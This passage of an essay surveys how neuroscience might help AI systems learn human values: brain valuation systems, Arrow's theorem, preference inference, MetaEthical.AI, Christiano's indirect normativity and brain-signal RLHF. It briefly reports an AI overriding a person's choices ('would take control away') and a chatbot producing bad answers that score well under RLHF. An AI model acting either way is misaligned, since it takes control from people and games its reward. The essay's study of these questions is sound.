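Muehlhauser also considered the more ambitious possibility that neuroscientists might find the desires people would endorse stored separately from their other desires. He relied on the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's account, in which at least three brain systems value options separately and all influence the final choice.

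The goal-directed system uses a model of cause and effect to search for the action with the best outcome. The habitual system stores how rewarding each action has been and repeats the successful ones. Dayan's example is an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese. If someone poisons the cheese, the goal-directed system can work out that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile. The habitual system has stored a value for pressing but nothing about the cheese, so it keeps favouring the lever. The reflexive system, which neuroscientists call Pavlovian, produces built-in reactions such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain. In an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, chicks kept walking towards food even though it moved away when they approached and came closer when they walked away.

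Economists describe a consistent chooser with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Real people's choices are too inconsistent to fit one. Muehlhauser suggested that the inconsistency might come from the conflict between the three systems. If the goal-directed system turned out to be consistent by itself, and if people would on reflection reject what the other two contribute, it might contain a "hidden" utility function that CEV could use. He was tentative about this. Nobody knew how the three systems combined to produce a choice, or whether the goal-directed one used anything like a coherent utility function.

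Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it would make CEV much easier. He joked that someone would then discover that love and friendship were in the other two systems. A parent who picks up a crying baby before thinking is probably not acting on a plan, and few parents would want to lose that impulse.

Even then, researchers disputed how separate the systems were. *The Neuroscience of Desire*, an earlier article by Muehlhauser, describes a debate over whether different systems give the same action conflicting values or all contribute to a single final valuation. He thought it too close to call but leaned towards a single valuation. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a brain-imaging experiment on learning signals in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had assigned to the habitual system. They found that these signals also reflected goal-directed calculations, which made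 the systems look less separate. A scan of that area would therefore pick up a mixture of habitual and goal-directed signals.

In 2019, Kevin Miller and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce much habitual behaviour without storing any values, by becoming more likely to repeat whatever it has done often. *Liking versus Wanting* likewise describes habits as a direct route from a cue to an action. If that is right, the habitual system contains no judgments about what is good that a value learner would need to reject, which makes Muehlhauser's task a little easier.

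Addiction makes it harder, because cravings don't behave like habits. People can usually stop a habitual action once they notice it, and stopping rarely upsets them. An addict who can't get the drug becomes anxious and frustrated, may devise elaborate plans to obtain it, and will snort it if injecting is impossible. *Liking versus Wanting* concludes that the craving sets up a goal, which the addict pursues through ordinary planning. On this view, the unwilling addict's goal-directed system is working towards what he wishes he didn't want, so isolating that system would not remove the craving from his values.

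### Whether the brain computes values at all

All of this assumes that the brain assigns values to options, and Hayden and Niv doubt that it usually does. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers everything from food to free time. Neuroeconomists call such a scale a common currency, and with one the brain could choose by comparing numbers. Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out values when they have to, but argue that most choices don't require it.

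Someone looking for a flat could give each one an overall score based on rent, size and location, and pick the highest. She could also compare rents, discard the expensive flats, and then compare locations. In laboratory studies where people choose which information to uncover, they tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving on to the next feature. Economists can still describe her choice as if she had scored each flat. Milton Friedman similarly argued that expert billiards players play as if they knew geometry.

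Signals that correlate with value can also arise in a system that never computes it. When bees need a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about twenty important ways, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout inaccurately assesses three or four of these and advertises the site if it seems good enough. Popular sites attract more scouts until the bees choose one. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find a weak correlation with the quality of the site, although no bee had worked out what the site was worth.

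Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns directly which action to take. Suppose four actions give a monkey 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A standard algorithm of this type may end up always choosing the third action, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This strategy yields the most juice possible, but you can't tell from the weights that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

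There are signs that people learn an option's value relative to the alternative it was paired with. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the right answer in its own pair. Someone who had learned a value for each option that didn't depend on its pair should have chosen the rewarding one.

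Much of the evidence for value signals comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in this area responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Other researchers have found responses that change less with the alternatives, but Hayden and Niv think most results fit a code for how options compare with each other. Reading such a code would reveal which of two options an animal prefers, which its choices already show, but not how much it values either one. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never seen the combination before. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

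They also describe a problem that better instruments would not solve. Suppose a group of neurons followed an animal's preferences perfectly. To show that these neurons encode value and not just preference, a researcher would need a case in which the two differ, but can measure the animal's values only by inferring them from its preferences.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, where monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple, the researchers infer that grape is worth three times as much to it. In the orbitofrontal cortex, they found some cells that encode the value of one of the offers, some that encode the value of the chosen juice, and some that encode which juice was chosen. These recordings could not show that the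 monkeys used these values to choose, because the values might instead guide attention, learning or emotion.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* by electrically stimulating the area in monkeys. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in the predicted direction, while a strong current made choices more erratic. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, calls such results "a long-sought validation for the construct of value". The stimulation study came out a few months before Hayden and Niv's article, so it isn't a direct reply.

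In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, a referee observed that the ideal experiment would stimulate only the neurons that encode the value of one option. But a current reaches neurons for both options, because they are mixed together in this area. Evidence from other animals is also less clear. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rodents chose as before when researchers shut down the medial part of the area, though this may mean only that the important neurons are elsewhere.

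Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) scanned people who were considering pairs of milkshakes in different amounts (*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*). Activity in several reward areas was similar for combinations that a person liked equally, even when the proportions differed, and changed when the person preferred one combination to another. We would expect this pattern if these areas encoded a single value for each combination. But attention and arousal could follow the same pattern, and the study tested only milkshakes, which are a very small part of what people care about.

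The stimulation experiments make it hard to dismiss the orbitofrontal signals as a by-product, at least in monkeys choosing juice, but they don't resolve Hayden and Niv's doubts about the scale. Nobody has shown that the cells' firing rates represent juice and friendship on the same scale, or that a given rate represents the same value when the options change. A value learner could predict choices without either property, but it would need both to measure how much more Anna cares about one thing than another.

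### Firing rates and Arrow's theorem

Muehlhauser wanted such a scale because people might still disagree even after an AI had correctly worked out what everyone would want on reflection. The AI would then need a rule for combining their preferences, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what such a rule can do.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with a voting paradox. Three people rank three options:

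| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | A | B | C |
| **Person 2** | B | C | A |
| **Person 3** | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore goes round in a circle and produces no collective ranking. Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

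- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which economists call ordinal information. Muehlhauser argued that the brain stores more than rankings. He claimed that utility has a natural unit, action potentials per second (the rate at which neurons fire), though economists had long held that it has none. He drew on the neuroeconomist Paul Glimcher, who defines subjective value as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. Firing rates are cardinal, so they show how far apart two options are as well as which is ahead. An AI could then add up everyone's rates and choose the option with the highest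 total.

This would work if one person's rates were comparable with another's, because adding them up meets all of Arrow's conditions. Without that comparability, cardinal numbers are not enough, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose Anna's numbers for A and B are 40 and 10. If her scale has no fixed relation to anyone else's, the rule must give the same result when her numbers are converted to a different scale, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm a day is. Adding 20 to each number and dividing by 30 turns 40 and 10 into 2 and 1. Other conversions can turn them into any two numbers, as long as the first is larger. Since the ranking of A and B may depend only on people's numbers for A and B, the rule can use only Anna's preference for A over B. The same is true for every person and every pair of options, so the rule can use only rankings, and Arrow's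 theorem applies.

An example with two people shows what is at stake in the choice of scale. Anna and her colleague Ben must decide whether their office should keep its smoking shelter (A) or replace it with a bicycle rack (B). The numbers are firing rates:

| | A (shelter) | B (bicycle rack) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 40 | 10 |
| **Ben** | 12 | 30 |
| **Total** | **52** | **40** |
| **Anna, on half the scale** | 20 | 5 |
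| **Total with Anna's scale halved** | **32** | **35** |

The shelter ranks higher under the first set of numbers, and the bicycle rack ranks higher under the second. Anna would make the same choices in either case, so observing her behaviour could not show which set is right.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised this objection in the discussion under Muehlhauser's article. He pointed out that modern economists already use cardinal utilities, which they derive from people's choices between gambles. If Anna is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C on her scale. Such choices fix the relative spacing of the options but not the size of the unit, so infinitely many scales describe her preferences equally well. Her brain may happen to use one of them, but Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to let that decide how much her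 wishes count. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve this problem and that it lay outside his article, which was about Arrow's theorem. By Sen's result, however, Muehlhauser's way around the theorem works only if someone solves this problem, so it does fall within the article's subject.

The details of neural coding make the unit look even less natural. The firing rate that researchers report depends on which cells they record, and it may also depend on which other options are available. *The Neuroscience of Desire* itself notes that the brain areas that make the final choice rescale values to spread the available options apart. The same apple could then produce a different rate next to a pear than next to a holiday, and a total of such rates could break Arrow's third condition even if it included only one person. An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen and can't count action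 potentials, so measuring firing rates directly usually means putting electrodes into the brain.

Another commenter, roystgnr, asked what would happen once people could modify themselves. He might start by multiplying his own utilities by 100, which would leave his decisions the same but give him far more influence on any collective choice. Real neurons could not fire a hundred times faster, but a smaller change would often be enough to alter the result. If Ben doubled his firing rates to 24 and 60, the bicycle rack would win by 70 to 64. An AI could ignore changes that people made on purpose, but it would then have to decide which version of each brain counts as the original, and what to do about people whose rates are naturally high. Craving raises the same problem without any tampering. If firing rates measure wanting, Anna would have more say over the smoking shelter before her first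 cigarette of the day.

### Other ways to combine or compare preferences

A group can escape Arrow's theorem without brain scans by giving up one of its conditions. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) agrees with current theorists that, strictly speaking, collective choice doesn't require comparing welfare between people, though it defends a looser version of the claim that it does. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. It always produces a collective ranking, but the order of A and B can change when someone moves one of them past a third option, even if everyone's preference between A and B stays the same. This lets people gain by falsely ranking their favourite's main rival low.

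People can also grade the options, from "excellent" to "terrible", and the group can rank them by their middle grades. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that Arrow's impossibility result applies again when people's standards differ enough. A shared set of grades is easier to arrange than a shared firing rate, but both fail if the same grade or rate means different things in different people.

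Reflection might reduce the problem. Majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the options lie along a line, such as from low to high taxes, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern. An AI that combined preferences after extrapolating them might therefore find fewer cycles than a pollster would today.

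The difficulty can also arise within one person. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that some of a person's values, such as health and loyalty, may have no common measure. If so, the brain has no use for more than a ranking of the options under each value, and Arrow's theorem applies to combining those rankings just as it does to combining voters' rankings. This could explain some of the inconsistency that Muehlhauser attributed to competing systems, in which case there would be no hidden utility function to find.

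Some researchers nevertheless hope to use brain signals to compare how much people value things. Scientific American's *Money Talks* describes an experiment by Philippe Tobler and colleagues in which activity in reward areas increased more in poorer participants than in richer ones as they learned to earn small sums. Tobler considered this a challenge to economists who say that nobody can compare utility between people. The result fits the common belief that a small sum matters more to someone who has little. But the poorer participants may also have paid closer attention, and reading the stronger signal as greater benefit assumes that the same signal reflects the same benefit in different brains.

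The JST project has the same aim, and its researchers cite Arrow's theorem as the reason. They plan to combine several physiological measures into an index of well-being that governments could use to judge policies, and eventually to estimate the index from camera images. By early 2023 they had chosen imaging methods and were designing tasks, but had not yet shown that the index is comparable between people. The economist Daniel Zizzo examined an earlier version of the neurobiological argument in *Neurobiological measurements of cardinal utility* (2002) and concluded that the evidence did not support it. He thought that dopamine, which some had taken for a measure of pleasure, helps the brain notice important events or learn from them.

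People make such comparisons in everyday life without brain scans. If Anna slightly prefers a walk and Ben badly wants a run, most people would say that they should run, and *Affect, desire and interpretation* defends this way of thinking against economists who call it meaningless. In *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization*, by Alexander Soutschek and colleagues, participants learned other people's preferences by watching them choose, then made decisions that weighed those preferences against each other. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented the preferences on a common scale, but that scale was in the brain of the person judging. Two judges could weigh Anna's preference against Ben's differently, and the scans would show only that each judge had a way of comparing the two preferences.

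A reply in the online discussion *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?* suggests starting from desires that are probably about equal in everyone. People have similar brains and behave similarly, so large hidden differences in how strongly they desire things would be surprising. Suppose a glass of water after a long run produces a rate of 40 in Anna and 20 in Ben, while relief from toothache produces a rate of 45 in each. If they want the water equally, Ben's rates need doubling, and the bicycle rack beats the shelter by 70 to 64. If they instead want relief from toothache equally, Ben's rates need no adjustment, and the shelter wins by 52 to 40.

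## Inferring a person's whole decision process from brain data

A model trained to predict Anna's choices from scans would repeat her mistakes, so some theorists want to model the whole process that turns a person's goals into actions. A computer could then work out what she would choose if she had the same goals but didn't make the mistakes. The difficulty is telling her goals from her mistakes.

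### Why behaviour is not enough

The standard way to infer goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. The reward function scores every action in every situation. Economists developed similar methods independently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

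Travellers mostly know where they want to go and are fairly good at getting there. This matters because the method depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. The usual assumption is that they make only random errors, choosing better options more often than worse ones. Even if Anna's smoking is a mistake, she smokes most mornings, so the program would infer that she values cigarettes.

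Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer needs such assumptions, however much behaviour they see. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the person's goals into behaviour and includes every bias and limitation. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy still has one equation with two unknowns, p and R.

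Suppose Anna passes a shop and buys cigarettes. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for walking on | What Anna does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational** (picks the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | Buys |
| **Anti-rational** (picks the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | Buys |
| **Fixed habit** (buys whatever the reward) | 0 | 0 | Buys |

A helper should bring Anna cigarettes if the rational account is true and keep them away from her if the anti-rational one is. If she has only a habit, it makes no difference. Watching her in other situations doesn't show which account is true, because each can fit whatever she does. For example, the rational account can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Asking her doesn't help either, since speaking is also an action, and an account that has her goals backwards can explain her words as another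 mistake.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. So whatever policy an AI follows for Anna, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mismatch between a policy and a reward function.

Assumptions weaker than perfect rationality are sometimes enough to infer a person's goals. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning, such as a newcomer who takes a slow route to work for a month before finding a better one. Under specific assumptions about how such a person improves, they either prove guarantees for particular methods of inferring the person's goals or show that no guarantee is possible. These assumptions may not fit Anna, who has smoked for years and may not be improving.

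*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, an early forum post, suggests giving a model of an ideal decision-maker every bias psychologists have found, then searching for the goals that would make it act like a human. Any bias psychologists have missed would be mistaken for a goal. To find more biases, researchers could pay people to pursue an assigned goal and see where they fall short. But people might care about other things during the task, such as finishing early, and their errors in a laboratory may not resemble their errors in deciding whether to smoke.

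### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. The absurd accounts of Anna are very simple by this measure.

A program can recover Anna's policy from any account of her with one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no account can be much shorter than the policy itself. The habit account is barely longer than the policy, since it only adds an instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward. The account in which she rationally wants to do exactly what she does adds only an instruction to score her actual choices 1 and everything else 0.

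A sensible account probably has to be longer, because it also identifies which parts of the policy are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to include the size of this effect for that person and for each kind of good. It would also need a standard of rationality, and people disagree about what is rational. When psychologists asked participants about this using a well-known puzzle involving gambles, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

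Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They admit that complexity depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the correct account is a single symbol. But reversed goals are a problem even if the conjecture is false. If we put a minus sign in front of Anna's reward in the correct account and have the planner reverse the sign again, the new account fits her behaviour equally well and is about as simple. So we can't reliably distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite by preferring simpler accounts.

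People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

### What brain data adds

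The proof applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and a good enough scan might reveal the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he looks confident. Someone who could follow the steps of her reasoning would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bets when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

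This only works if the observer knows what each part of Anna's reasoning stands for, and nerve cells aren't labeled the way a programmer might label a variable "chance of winning". Recordings that showed her brain forecasting the effects of smoking and comparing them with the alternative would rule out a pure habit. Suppose researchers then traced her purchases to one signal and her wish to quit to another. They could call the craving an error that interferes with her wish for health, or call the wish for health a result of social pressure that interferes with what she wants, and both descriptions would match the mechanism. Tracing the craving to a separate habitual or reflexive system wouldn't decide between them, because such a system may also produce things she values.

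Armstrong is more hopeful in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up post in which he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People already agree fairly well about when someone is angry, or when drink has impaired their judgement, so a value learner could adopt the assumptions people use. In the comments, he suggests looking in the brain for the raw material of preferences, meaning a person's mental model of a situation together with a label that marks some outcome as better or worse.

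A critic replied that someone would still have to decide which models and labels are the person's own. When Anna imagines what her mother would say about her smoking, her brain may run a small model of her mother, with its own labels for good and bad, and a value learner shouldn't mistake those for Anna's. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say they could not do this within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach than about any other. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was, for now, mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

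Armstrong's assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that people are rational. Few people would object to ruling out the account in which Anna always tries to get what she least wants. But her brain probably labels the cigarette good in one model and bad in another, and she needs help with that conflict.

Even correctly separating a person's goals from their mistakes could be dangerous. If an AI maximises Anna's reward function and correctly models her planner as faulty, it can often do better by overriding her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences "would take control away" from them. Their formalism does not yet capture the value of making one's own decisions.

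### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, tried to state the necessary assumptions precisely enough for a computer. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced the result, MetaEthical.AI, a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. Its input is a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Ku thinks it would probably also work with whole-brain emulations, which are simulations detailed enough to respond as the original brains would.

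*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the procedure:

1. Look for a decision algorithm that describes each brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. Translating a brain state into these terms and then running the algorithm must give the same result as letting the brain run and translating afterwards.
2. Among the candidates, favour an algorithm that describes the brain compactly, explains as much of it as possible, and makes the person's beliefs consistent and their choices effective.
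3. Identify the standards by which the person decides what to value and how to make decisions. Ku calls these higher-order criteria.
4. Simulate all the ways the person could go on from here. Combine the values they would end up with, giving more weight to futures that are likely, that follow the person's own criteria well, and in which they remain recognisably themselves.
5. Work out what in the world these values refer to, and combine the values of different people into a single ranking for the AI to act on.

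The requirement that choices be effective is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. It counts against the anti-rational account of Anna. But by itself it favours the account in which everything she does is exactly what she wants, since her choices would then be perfectly effective. To avoid this, the program has to find something else in her brain, such as a standard by which she rejects her craving.

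Anna's own standards also determine what counts as a mistake. A reader asked how Ku would recognise a distortion of someone's values, given that "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. If Anna firmly believes that cravings shouldn't guide her, a change caused by a craving is clearly a distortion. If she also believes that life is too short to refuse small pleasures, the answer depends on how the simulations weigh the two standards.

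A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* (2021) doubted that a brain contains enough information to reveal what a person wants. A thermostat's metal strip opens or closes a switch, but you can't tell what temperature the thermostat is aiming for unless you know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that people can think of outside things as the causes of what they sense, and that a model of the brain can capture such thoughts. The commenter answered that a being able to predict every particle in Anna's brain would have no need to mention her wants. If it did describe her wants, it should use her own standards for what counts as wanting something.

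Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, but no real computer could run the full program on a brain. MetaEthical.AI is better understood as a definition of what a value learner should aim at. Ku accepts that a practical system would estimate the answer from all kinds of evidence about people, which wouldn't have to include brain scans.

### Christiano's formalization of indirect normativity

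*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) instead uses brain data to define a process that would work out the right values for an AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls giving an AI such a process, rather than a list of values, "indirect normativity". Christiano's process is one person thinking for a very long time.

*Formalizing Value Extrapolation* describes a procedure in which researchers collect brain-imaging data from a volunteer and define a simulated person, H, by a search through possible models for one that explains the data. They then describe a hypothetical world in which H has practically unlimited computing power and time to decide what is good. H would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and some colleagues, perhaps copies of itself. The process eventually outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. Nobody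 has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs to reason about what H would conclude, much as a person can estimate the answer to a long sum.

The scans therefore only identify whose thinking counts. Nobody has to find values in them or label parts of the brain as goals or errors, because H is supposed to sort out its own goals and errors by thinking. This avoids much of the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes. Christiano only needs a model that behaves like the volunteer, and simplicity is a reasonable guide to prediction.

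Researchers would still have to identify the right model from the data. A three-millimetre fMRI voxel in the cortex contains several hundred thousand nerve cells, so very different patterns of activity can produce the same image. A model could therefore reproduce the volunteer's blood flow perfectly while misrepresenting how she reasons.

A commenter raised another problem by imagining that the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the scans, a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The definition of H would still be exact, since it could begin with a search for the file that matches the code. But an AI that could not do this search would not even learn from the definition that H opposes torture. Christiano hoped that a capable AI would recognise the definition's purpose and learn about H by watching people or asking them. Much of its practical knowledge of human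 values would then come from ordinary evidence.

Ku objected that Christiano's proposal would simulate the whole person, including "all their biases", and that H might stagnate or slowly go mad in such strange circumstances. If Anna were the volunteer, H would start out with her cravings and excuses. Christiano noted that H might change its view of how much hypothetical people matter if it discovered that it was hypothetical. Theorists disagree more generally about how to idealise a person without turning them into someone else. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

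In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, Mitchell Porter complained that Christiano leaves all the hard work to simulated people. Porter wanted neuroscientists to explain how humans make decisions, identify the essentials of that process, and improve it by its own standards. His proposal is close to Ku's plan and raises the labelling problem again, because someone has to decide which parts of the process are essential.

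### Neuropsychology as a starting assumption

Neuroscience could also help a system learn a person's values without scanning them. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) propose using general findings about human motivation as the system's initial guess, which it then refines by observing people. A system that starts with a better guess needs fewer examples and, if it is already acting in the world, should do less harm while it learns.

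Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that inference could start from the reward systems all mammals share, which neuroscientists group under headings such as play, grief, fear, rage, lust and care. Humans have built on these systems with practices like storytelling and gift-giving, and have added further values through thousands of years of deliberation and culture. A learner given this knowledge would not have to discover from scratch that parents protect their children, and would assign a low probability to the theory that parents secretly want their children hurt.

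Such knowledge can therefore supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour cannot. It is less useful for learning people's considered preferences, because humans inherit both rage and care from their mammalian ancestors, and knowing this does not show which they would act on after reflection.

The findings may also be wrong. Many published results in psychology and biology have failed to replicate, so Sarma and colleagues want researchers to repeat the most important experiments before anyone builds the results into an AI. Researchers also disagree about basic questions, such as where emotions come from. Jaak Panksepp traced them to brain systems that evolution has conserved across mammals, while Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct them through social inference. If Barrett is right, the list of shared reward systems is a poor starting point.

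### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a way to learn more from the evidence that value learners already have. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never seen the cousin avoid a scorpion, but he can infer the preference from others that the cousin almost certainly has, such as wanting to stay healthy. An AI could predict people's attitudes to new technologies and unprecedented disasters in the same way. This would help with Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, who would object to losing the solar system although he has never heard of it.

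De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for these inferences. An outcome's total value to a person is the value it has for its own sake plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they care about. Suppose Anna values the pleasure of smoking at 10, serious illness at −200, and staying well at 0. She believes that smoking raises her risk of illness from 5% to 8%, so its total value to her is 10 − 200 × 0.03 = 4, and she smokes. If the true increase is from 5% to 25%, the formula gives 10 − 200 × 0.20 = −30.

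Replacing Anna's beliefs with accurate ones turns her present preference into an estimate of what she would want if she knew the facts, without a brain scan. De Font-Reaulx uses a similar example of a misinformed smoker, but leaves open whether an AI should follow the person's actual preference or the corrected one. The formula takes the 10 and the −200 as given, but after a month's thought Anna might care less about the pleasure or more about her health, and better statistics would not predict that.

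Someone also has to find those numbers. De Font-Reaulx would infer them from behaviour, using whatever the AI already knows about the person. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies and the AI knows that he hates them, it can infer that he probably meant to take the tuna. This is sensible, but it assumes that Ben's values and actions mostly fit together, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described remains. To support his approach, de Font-Reaulx cites evidence that brains calculate expected value on a common scale, but Hayden and Niv dispute that they do. Developers could try his method with present-day data, which is a practical advantage.

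### Whether scans will arrive in time

Ben Goertzel suggested in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) that computers might combine everyone's goals and beliefs once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery, perhaps within a few decades. In the comments, Tim Tyler asked what would happen "if we get intelligent machines long before such scans become possible". Two years later, Porter predicted that nonhuman AI would most likely exist by the time anyone could emulate a human brain.

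They have been right so far. By late 2026, AI systems do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, while the most detailed brain maps cover only the whole brains of small animals or tiny pieces of larger brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings of about 75,000 of its cells made while the mouse was alive. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and roughly a million times the volume of that piece. Both teams made their maps by slicing dead tissue and photographing it with electron microscopes, which can't be done to a living person like Anna. In living people, implanted electrodes reach only a minute share of the cells, and fMRI covers the whole brain but can't distinguish individual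 cells.

Knowing a brain's wiring is also not enough to reproduce what it does. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. In 2018 Sarma and colleagues described an international project still working towards a realistic simulation of the worm, and no simulation yet reproduces everything it does. Work on flies has been more encouraging. A fairly simple simulation based on the FlyWire map correctly predicted cells involved in feeding and grooming, though these behaviours are much simpler than deciding whether to give up smoking.

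The delay matters most for Ku's full procedure and for Christiano's simulated person, which need far more detailed data than anyone can collect from a living human. It matters much less for Sarma and colleagues, who need only general findings, and not at all for de Font-Reaulx.

Goertzel replied to Tyler that an AI built to please people might develop the scanning technology itself. Tyler answered that this was "assuming a solution to the problem that needs to be solved", because an AI that reliably pleased people would already have the right goals. But an AI may be able to help with brain research without a complete and correct account of human values, as long as it follows instructions and lets people check and correct its work. Its developers would still have to make it that trustworthy before they had the scans.

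## Training AI systems on brain responses

Developers can make some use of Anna's brain responses without a map of her brain. They can record the responses while she watches a robot or reads a chatbot's answer, then train the system to produce more of whatever seems to please her. Researchers have trained robots on simple tasks this way since at least 2010, and a recent proposal would extend the method to chatbots.

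### Adding a brain signal to human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a reward model fitted to annotators' choices between answers. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting far from how it wrote before this training, because if its writing can change too much, it tends to produce bad answers that score well.

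In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026), who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain". Annotators would wear an EEG headset or lie in an fMRI scanner while they evaluated a finished answer. A computer would turn each recording into a number, B, and training would maximise the average of

r + αB − β log(π/π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the chatbot now gives this answer, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The last term is the penalty for drift. Developers choose α and β, which set the weights of the brain signal and the penalty.

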